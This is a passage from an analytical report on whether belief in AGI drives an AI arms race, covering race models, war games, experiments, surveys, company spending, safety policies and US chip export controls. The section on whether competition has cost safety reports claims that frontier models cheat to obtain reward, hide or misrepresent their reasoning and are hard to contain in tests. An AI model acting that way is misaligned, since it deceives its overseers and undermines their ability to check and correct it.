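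A round is in effect the time one country needs to notice that the other has accelerated and to respond. Restraint is easier to keep up if cheating is easy to detect, and harder if both countries expect AGI very soon. Abraham and colleagues stress verification because a government must detect cheating before it can punish it.

If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, a country that would earn more before AGI by accelerating alone has another reason to do so. In this version, the effect of believing that AGI is near depends on how dangerous AGI seems. If being first seems worth the harm, a short wait makes restraint harder, because there is less time to profit from the cautious path. If the harm seems to outweigh the benefit of being first, a short wait makes restraint easier, because there is less time to profit from going faster.

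Root (2026), another RAND author, reaches a partly similar conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finding that conditions for cooperation to limit the spread of AGI could arise when the model includes risks that build up over time.

### What the games leave open

These models can show when racing is a best reply, but not that anyone is racing. Abraham and colleagues begin by stating that companies around the world are racing to develop AGI, and they assume that governments direct the pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma by changing the payoffs to fit their own beliefs about AGI. They had no new evidence about the US or Chinese governments, whose officials may hold different beliefs.

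The two games can also produce the same behavior. If both countries accelerate, an observer cannot tell whether each would have done so regardless of what the other did, or did so only because it feared the other would. To find out, the observer would need to know what officials on each side expect AGI to do and what they think the other side expects.

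## Simulation games, experiments and surveys

Researchers can study how governments might behave in an AGI race by having people play through a simulated one. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu as AI becomes more capable. By 2024, its facilitators had overseen 43 games in four years. They reported that racing made the simulated world less stable, and that players repeatedly negotiated international agreements that proved hard to maintain. Weak cybersecurity and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

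The agreements are more surprising than the racing, since the rules give every team a rival from the start. But the facilitators were describing patterns they had noticed, and they didn't run a version of the game without rivals for comparison, so their observations can't show how much of the racing came from the players and how much from the rules.

### Mock crises for policymakers

RAND runs shorter exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players from government, research and industry discuss a crisis and recommend what the US president should do. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours. Each run lasts two hours, so a typical one had about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

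*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company tells the government that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct support.

Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Players who stressed safety were more willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

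All the players faced the same scenario, but their recommendations varied with whether they believed that reaching AGI first would bring a lasting lead. This gives some support to the claim that such a belief changes decisions. The evidence would be stronger if RAND had assigned the beliefs at random, because someone who already favors a hard line on China may find the idea of a first-mover advantage attractive as a justification. The scenario also presented the Chinese program as reported intelligence, so the players had much less reason than real officials to question whether China was racing.

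Not all the players assumed that an advantage would last, though. They debated how a Chinese AGI would endanger the United States and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether an early lead would last. They also recognized that they would have to judge technical claims from a company that was asking for help.

Other governments have tried similar exercises. *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a full day of scenarios that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, ran in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. The report recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because they may have little time. Officials who spend a day responding to an imaginary AGI crisis could well leave thinking that a real one is more likely. Organizers could check this by asking players for their forecasts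 before and after the game.

### An experiment on speed and safety

Few behavioral experiments have tested how people trade safety for speed in a technology race. The most relevant is Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired the participants, and each played a company developing a technology.

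In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

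A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han set this maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. A loser faced no setback and kept the payments from each round.

These rules reward a very small lead. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players always choose Safe, each gets 59 units. If one chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize but has a 10% risk of losing everything, for an average of about 99 units. So even at the highest risk, a player who expected the other to always choose Safe had a strong reason to choose Unsafe at least once.

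Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). In the 10% condition, which they added later, people chose Unsafe more often than in either of the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. People who had picked riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

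The other player's last move seemed to matter more. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Someone who would otherwise switch half the time would then switch about 65% of the time. This looks like the last step from belief to arms race, in which rivals respond in kind.

But two bold people who are paired will both choose Unsafe often, even if neither is responding to the other. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for such differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

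The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead, so the leaders may simply have been those most inclined to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han made these comparisons only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

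Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks in a race than they would alone. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI that escaped control could harm everyone. The participants, 44% of them from South Africa and 11% from Poland, were recruited through a website for paid studies and may behave quite differently from the heads of AI companies.

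Results from language models reveal little about what people would do, so the models are a poor substitute when suitable players are scarce. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven models on the same game. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond very differently to risk and to their opponents. Some recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or calculating the value of a choice, and changing the labels for the two options could change their decisions.

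### Telling people about an arms race

Survey experiments can test whether talk of a race makes people want one. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes the center's 2018 survey of about 2,000 Americans. The researchers told all participants that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some participants then read one of three short articles, while a control group read none.

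One article quoted a national security official who wanted the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk's warning that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The last gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. The researchers then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

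Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead did little, perhaps because people had already read that a race was starting. Hawking's warning also had no clear effect, which is odd because it was about the same danger as Musk's. Three articles and two questions gave six chances to find an effect, so this one result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

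Many respondents wanted both policies. On average, respondents weakly agreed with each, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). The experiment also had no group that had heard nothing about an arms race, so it can't show the effect of the phrase itself. Researchers could test that by describing the same American and Chinese spending to one group as a race and to another as ordinary investment, but such tests appear to be scarce.

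### What researchers believed about scaling

An arms race driven by scaling would start with the belief that scaling will yield AGI, and many researchers did not hold that belief. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report by a panel of 24 researchers. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

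The respondents may not be typical even of the society's members, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. AAAI (2025) warns about this bias in its chapter on robots and other AI with a body, a topic that 31% of participants chose. The question was also about current approaches, so someone who expected scale to work once developers had added new training methods could still have answered "unlikely". The 76% therefore reflects opinions on something close to the strict scaling hypothesis. The survey predates the large gains of 2026 on tests of unfamiliar problems, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

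A larger survey, led by Katja Grace, asked experts when AI would reach certain milestones. Rendall and colleagues report that 2,778 experts took part in 2023 and together gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. The date depended heavily on the wording. When the researchers asked when AI would be able to take over every human occupation, the 50% date moved to 2116, although a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job.

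The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can expect AGI by 2047 and also think that it will require new ideas.

More than half of the participants in Grace's survey also gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people on most tasks. This forecast has some bearing on whether the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead, but it doesn't establish whether rivals would catch up by copying the leader.

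### What the public wants

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI, but not unconditionally. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June. US leadership was extremely or very important to 43% of them and somewhat important to another 34%. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

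RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race for dominance. That may read too much into answers about U.S. leadership, since someone can want American companies to lead because of jobs or medicine without wanting the government to hurry.

Many voters choose AI safety even when pollsters mention a drawback. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In March 2025, 2,299 registered voters had answered a similar question in a similar way. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative.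 Jones (2026) describes a poll with similar results in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*.

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, and the coalition of artists' organizations that funded the poll Jones describes wants stronger copyright protection. Both helped decide what voters were asked. Survey respondents also lose nothing by accepting a Chinese lead, and they might feel differently after a Chinese company released a much better model.

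In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans said that China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% said the United States was, although American companies had the strongest public models. The gap was smaller in GovAI's 2018 survey, in which 52% rated Chinese AI research above average or the best in the world and 46% said the same of American research. Believing that a rival is ahead could make people more willing to race or make them think the race is already lost.

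There is less evidence from China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found support for regulating AI highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. But a government can both regulate AI and race to develop it, for example by restricting chatbots while funding the fastest possible research. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* found less support for a pause in AI development among students at leading Chinese universities than 2023 polls had found among American adults, where support ranged from 51% to 61%. This compares students with a national sample, so the gap may reflect age and education more than nationality.

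### When a few believers are enough

Most of the researchers in the 2025 survey doubted that scaling would produce AGI, and American voters say they would accept some delay for safety. A race could still happen, because neither group decides how many chips a company buys or what a government spends. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that important members of the Biden administration grew more worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Three ideas became popular in American policy circles: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate everyone else. According to Transformer, these ideas helped turn rivalry with China into a strategy of keeping China from building AGI first.

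The people who make these decisions may also differ systematically from the researchers who answer surveys. Researchers have more reason to choose a company with many chips over a university if they believe in scaling than if they doubt it. A survey of mostly academics could then find widespread doubt while the heads of the largest laboratories had almost none. Officials who took their advice mainly from those laboratories would hear much more confidence than the profession as a whole felt.

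An official who agrees with the doubters might still want to race. "Unlikely" could mean a one-in-ten chance, and someone who thinks losing to China would be a catastrophe might consider that high enough to justify racing.

Better surveys of researchers or voters would do little to settle whether belief in AGI drives the build-up. The most useful respondents would be the few dozen people who set budgets in the leading companies and governments, but many of them have reasons to hide what they think. An executive raising money has a reason to sound sure that AGI is near, and an official negotiating with a rival may want to seem more or less determined than they are.

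## What AI companies have done under competition

Public companies have to report their spending, even if the people who set their AI budgets hide their views on AGI. Most of their AI spending is capital expenditure (capex), which pays for assets that last for years, such as data centers and their chips.

### What the largest companies have spent

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly capital spending totals for the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers. The 2026 total includes months that companies have not yet reported, and the 2027 total is a forecast.

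| Year | Capex (billions of dollars) | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 | 777 | +87% |
| 2027 | about 1,100 | about +42% |

Total spending fell slightly in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. But Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled that year, so companies were probably moving money into AI before they raised their overall budgets. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses company filings and a broader definition of spending that includes some leases. By its count, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent a total of nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, and their spending has grown 70% a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023.

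The four largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have since increased their spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined spending plans for the year rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Google alone has committed to $924 billion in future purchases, so it could not slow its spending quickly.

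These companies used to pay for such projects easily with cash from their operations. Epoch AI found that this cash was growing by only 23% a year and projected that capital spending would exceed it around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they brought in.

The best-known project is Stargate, which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025. Its $500 billion figure is a four-year target and overlaps with Oracle's capital spending, so it can't simply be added to the totals above.

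The compute used to train the largest language models has grown four- to fivefold a year, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that data on the leading companies' models have been scarce since early 2025. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Because chips also improved, its computing power grew about 17-fold. OpenAI expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can quadruple their compute every year for much longer. Once they use most of the world's supply, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year to sustain that pace, which would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

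### How much of the spending is for AGI

The companies trying to build AGI use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and xAI at the end of 2025. Together they used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation worldwide. OpenAI used about half of its compute that year for research and training and half to serve users. If the other four divided theirs the same way, the five companies used about a fifth of the world's AI compute to develop their models.

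Even that fifth was not all for AGI, since a company that sells a coding assistant has to keep improving it. The other four-fifths went to chatbots, cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. The one-fifth share may be higher now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

Customer demand is strong. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in the latest results from Amazon or Google. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, justified the spending as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and predicted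 that Amazon's cloud business would reach a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years.

But some of the cloud companies' largest customers are AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. When Amazon builds a data center to meet ordinary demand, that demand may come from Anthropic's plans to train a more general model, so Amazon could profit from a race to AGI even if it doesn't expect anyone to build AGI.

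Other companies do connect their spending to AGI. OpenAI announced Stargate as a critical step on the path to AGI, and also promised jobs and American leadership. Meta says it is building "personal superintelligence" for everyone, but it also tells investors that its Muse models, though expensive to run, will become highly profitable as computing gets more efficient. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. Under such a definition, it makes little sense to ask whether the two companies want AGI or profit.

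### The DeepSeek test

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled the best American ones. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model R1 was built on, with about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta had used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips to train a comparable model. DeepSeek's results with so little compute made buying enormous numbers of chips look like a poor way to stay ahead.

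Nvidia's shares fell 13% before the market opened on January 27, 2025, after DeepSeek's model release, which the investor Marc Andreessen called "AI's Sputnik moment", Fortune (2025) reported. Two days later, the heads of Microsoft and Meta defended their AI spending. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that investing very heavily would be "a strategic advantage over time", according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft, Meta defend hefty AI spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world* (2025). He also said it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for Meta's capital spending, Quartz reported.

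Satya Nadella of Microsoft appealed to the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. Nadella argued that people would use more AI if it became cheaper. The argument depends on how much more they would use, because if the price of using a model falls by 90%, total spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold.

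None of the large companies cut capital spending. Microsoft's quarterly capex was $22.6 billion, according to IT Brew (2025), and doubled to $45.2 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Meta planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025 and later raised its forecast to at least $70 billion. Lightwave reported that hyperscalers' data center capex rose 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated.

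*Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün et al., 2026) argues that R1 increased resource use by attracting many new users and encouraging developers to build reasoning models, which may write about 800 hidden tokens to produce an 80-token answer. This overstates DeepSeek's influence, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning model months earlier. Some companies had also announced their spending plans before the markets reacted to R1. The Stargate partners presented theirs one day after R1's release, and Meta announced its 2025 budget three days after that.

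Even so, the companies had almost two years to change course and instead sped up. A company seeking profit could reason as Nadella did, while one racing to AGI could reason that DeepSeek's methods would get it there sooner and that a rival was closer than it had thought. The speed-up is harder to explain if the large cloud companies were spending mainly because they expected a technical lead to last, since R1 suggested that leads were short. But R1 would not have discouraged anyone who expected the decisive lead to come only once AI could improve itself.

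Competition can favor a smaller training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of the earlier GPT-4.5, probably because market pressure made the company unwilling to wait for a larger run. Over the same period, OpenAI's yearly spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

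### Rivals as a reason for speed

Zuckerberg argues for speed in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He calls AI "likely the most competitive industry in history" and writes that companies copy each other's innovations within months. Because people want the best model available, he argues, "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He warns that a policy that delayed American releases by a month could put the country's lead at risk.

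This is mostly an argument about market share, and it fits a contest in which the company in second place today can lead next year. Later in the essay, though, he describes something much closer to a race for a decisive strategic advantage. Once AI can improve itself, he writes, any lab that does not devote substantial compute to this "will inherently fall behind". A self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and so become more powerful than everyone else's systems combined. He proposes that several companies reach that point at about the same time, each with enough compute to check the others. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he worried more about centralization than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

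On this reasoning, a company that fears a single winner has to keep up with the leader, and the leader will see it catching up. Zuckerberg may sincerely believe this, but Meta has trailed the leading developers and would gain from most of the policies he recommends, including faster data center construction and looser rules on training data. He concedes that it might be safer to take more time over new risks if American companies' lead grew to more than a few months.

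### AGI as a sales pitch

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that AI companies use the promise of AGI to attract investment. If AGI always seems about to arrive, investors have a reason to keep paying for computing infrastructure. Governments also have an excuse not to regulate existing AI, because the race seems to have its own momentum. The institute thinks warnings about existential risk have the same effect because they make flawed products look all-powerful.

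*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* explains why such a promise could last. A company that promises a particular drug eventually has to show that it works, but AGI is so vaguely defined, and its supposed benefits so distant, that a disappointing product does not disprove the promise.

Companies that need outside investment have an incentive to talk about AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic have needed huge sums from investors, and they talk about AGI far more than Amazon, which has its own revenue to spend. But people who believe in AGI are also more likely to found or join a company like OpenAI, so the same pattern would appear if everyone were sincere. PPC Land points out that Zuckerberg's essay never mentions advertising, the business that pays for Meta's compute. The omission makes the essay look like public relations, which it partly is, but it is little evidence of what he expects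 AI to do.

Later events have also weakened some of the institute's argument. It called the AI models of the time shallow and said that talk of AGI hid this, but by November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted his chief scientist's proposal for limits on the whole industry, which would be odd if companies talked about danger only to impress investors and escape regulation. However, an established company can benefit from rules that burden newcomers.

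If investors pay for data centers because they expect AGI, their belief drives the spending even if the executives pitching AGI don't believe in it.

### Whether competition has cost safety

The clearest written evidence is in the companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 states that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI promises to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause alone, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is much like the reasoning of the teams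 in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who skimp on safety because their rivals might.

Testing also seems to have become shorter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months, and that people familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both explanations could be true, and the length of a test is only a rough measure of its quality.

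*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of November 24, draws on more than two dozen sources. It reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, which have been hard to contain in tests. According to the report, training that rewards success has also made models better at cheating to get the reward, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning. Some insiders want to stop training new models, and some fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

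The sources are anonymous, and the most worried employees may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. The technical problems would exist even with only one AI company. Competition matters because it limits the time available to solve them, and Mills gives little direct evidence of how much time has been lost.

The same report shows that both companies have held back models they could presumably have sold, at least for now. Withholding a model means giving up revenue, so this is evidence that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence that a company has stopped racing to AGI, because its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Unreleased models have also caused harm, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company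 had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Such a delay is stronger evidence of restraint, because it also postpones the next advance. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Both companies have also given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. These evaluators can embarrass a company that takes too many risks, but they cannot stop it. Competition also limits what they can publish, and it led Anthropic to redact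 most of METR's best evidence on how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

Rivals can also act together when a danger is specific enough. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, concerned weaknesses the companies' models had found in methods for protecting data. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and begun adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research, and neither had to give up much of its competitive position.

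### Tracing belief and response

The third step from belief to arms race is that beliefs about AGI change how much companies spend. The best evidence comes from the specialist developers, which spent heavily on training before their sales could justify it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving users in 2024, and that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, nearly as much as its revenue of $4.5 billion. Both companies were clearly betting on much better models. The bet paid off commercially for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, so an investor with no interest in AGI could have made the same bet.

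A company's willingness to accept second place may be more revealing. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A company that expected the first AGI to dominate everyone would be foolish to rent a competitor the computing power to build it. In this deal, xAI acted more like a supplier of computing power than a company racing to build AGI first, though it is still competing, since it continues to expand Colossus 2.

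The fourth link, that rivals respond in kind, is harder to observe. The large companies raised their spending at the same time, but they all saw the same rise in demand and the same improvements in AI, so their budgets could have risen together even if they had ignored each other. OpenAI's clause about rivals' safeguards is better evidence because OpenAI stated in advance how it might respond to another company, although the clause concerns safety rather than spending.

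A good test of whether competition sets a company's pace would need a rival to slow down for its own reasons while demand stayed the same. Anthropic's delay in pretraining may have been such a case. If OpenAI knew about the delay and slowed down too, that would suggest its pace depended on Anthropic's. If it knew and carried on as planned, profit or its own ambitions would better explain its pace. Companies rarely publish their training schedules, but METR now has access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's and may be able to find out whether OpenAI slowed down in response.

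## What the United States government has done, and why

Ben Buchanan was one of a small group of people who brought the belief that computing power drives AI into American policy. He worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) before he advised the Biden White House. In his 2020 CSET paper, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, he explained to policymakers that modern AI has three ingredients: data, algorithms and computing power. His main example was GPT-3. OpenAI's engineers filtered almost a trillion words down to about 540 gigabytes of text, designed a model with 175 billion parameters and trained it on powerful computers for days. GPT-3 then wrote some text that 88% of readers found convincingly human.

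Buchanan considered computing power the most important of the three ingredients, though the triad itself doesn't rank them. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, also published in 2020, in Foreign Affairs, he wrote that policymakers gave a great deal of attention to data and algorithms, where China did well, and neglected computing power, "a powerful point of leverage between nations". Chip factories are harder to copy than published algorithms, and the United States and its allies dominate several stages of making advanced chips.

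Buchanan traces this conviction to the scaling laws. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he said that OpenAI's 2020 paper gave mathematical support to an intuition about computing power that only a few people had. He and several colleagues who shared it joined the White House in 2021, before they could prove they were right.

### A number that officials could count

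*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that the scaling laws made compute look like a single measure of how advanced a model was. Progress also depended on data and algorithms, but a developer's compute budget seemed to predict it best. Claims that some abilities appear suddenly once a model is large enough made this measure more appealing, because they suggested that a rival might cross a dangerous threshold.

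The number also suited the way governments enforce rules. Officials can set a performance limit for chips, require a license to export anything above it and check shipments, but they can't easily find out what a foreign army plans to do with a model.

The US government also used compute to decide which American models to monitor. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations because they might help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In that case, belief in scaling led to more oversight of American companies, which suggests that speeding them up was not the government's only aim. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

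Gupta and Reddie think compute is a bad measure of danger. The Ukrainian military uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware about a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 chip. Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset, is designed for training models to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Limits on the best chips would do little to stop either use.

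Their objection is strong if the aim is to keep AI out of weapons, but weaker if the aim is to stay ahead in general-purpose models, which depend heavily on compute as well as on better methods. Restricting the best chips therefore suggests that officials were worried about more than drones. It doesn't show that they were worried about AGI, since designing nuclear weapons also takes a lot of computing power.

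### The chip controls of October 2022

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced the new approach on September 16, 2022. He said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

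In the speech, Sullivan grouped AI with microelectronics and quantum information systems as one of three families of vital technologies, alongside biotechnology and clean energy. He did not mention AGI. As a recent example of what export controls could do, he said American and allied restrictions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment.

Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the aim as "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization", as well as for intelligence gathering and surveillance. The bureau discussed nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare at some length. It noted that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, but did not give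 AGI as a reason for the controls.

The bureau already had military reasons in 2015, when it restricted exports to four Chinese organizations because it believed their supercomputers were helping with nuclear weapons. It added others in 2019 and 2021 because of their military ties. These restrictions began five years before the OpenAI paper on scaling laws, so American officials had reasons to keep powerful computers away from Chinese weapons designers that didn't depend on a theory of AGI.

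The big change in 2022 was that the controls covered a whole country. The bureau also justified this, saying that China deliberately removes barriers between civilian and military research, so a seller often can't tell who will end up using a chip. But officials also had a broader aim. Arnold & Porter (2022), a law firm, reports that at a public briefing a few days after announcing the controls, the bureau connected them to Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible". The government would not need a lead that large if it only wanted to hinder particular weapons.

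According to Gupta and Reddie, the limits applied to a chip's total processing power and to how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Both matter for training a large model, which needs many chips working together, and for the simulations that weapons designers run on supercomputers. The technical details therefore don't show which use worried officials more.

### AGI enters the recommendations

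The clearest official call for an AGI race came two years later, from outside the executive branch. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes ten key recommendations, the first of which is a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, so that the project would receive national priority.

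The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That addition goes well beyond most definitions of AGI and is close to superintelligence. A program with this goal would not have met it even if its systems matched the best human experts in every field.

In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said that "AGI seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought.

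This precautionary case for racing is very hard to refute, because it holds that the United States should hurry even if intelligence agencies find no large Chinese AGI program, in case they have missed one. A Chinese official who reasoned the same way would conclude that China should race the United States, and would have better evidence, since the American recommendation was public.

All 12 commissioners approved the report, but the commission only advises Congress. Federal funding was far below the scale the recommendation implied. Levin and Maas estimated that a modern Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year in 2020 terms. According to Transformer, the Defense Department's AI budget request for 2024 was $1.8 billion, about 2% of that amount. The government was letting private companies pay for nearly all of the build-up.

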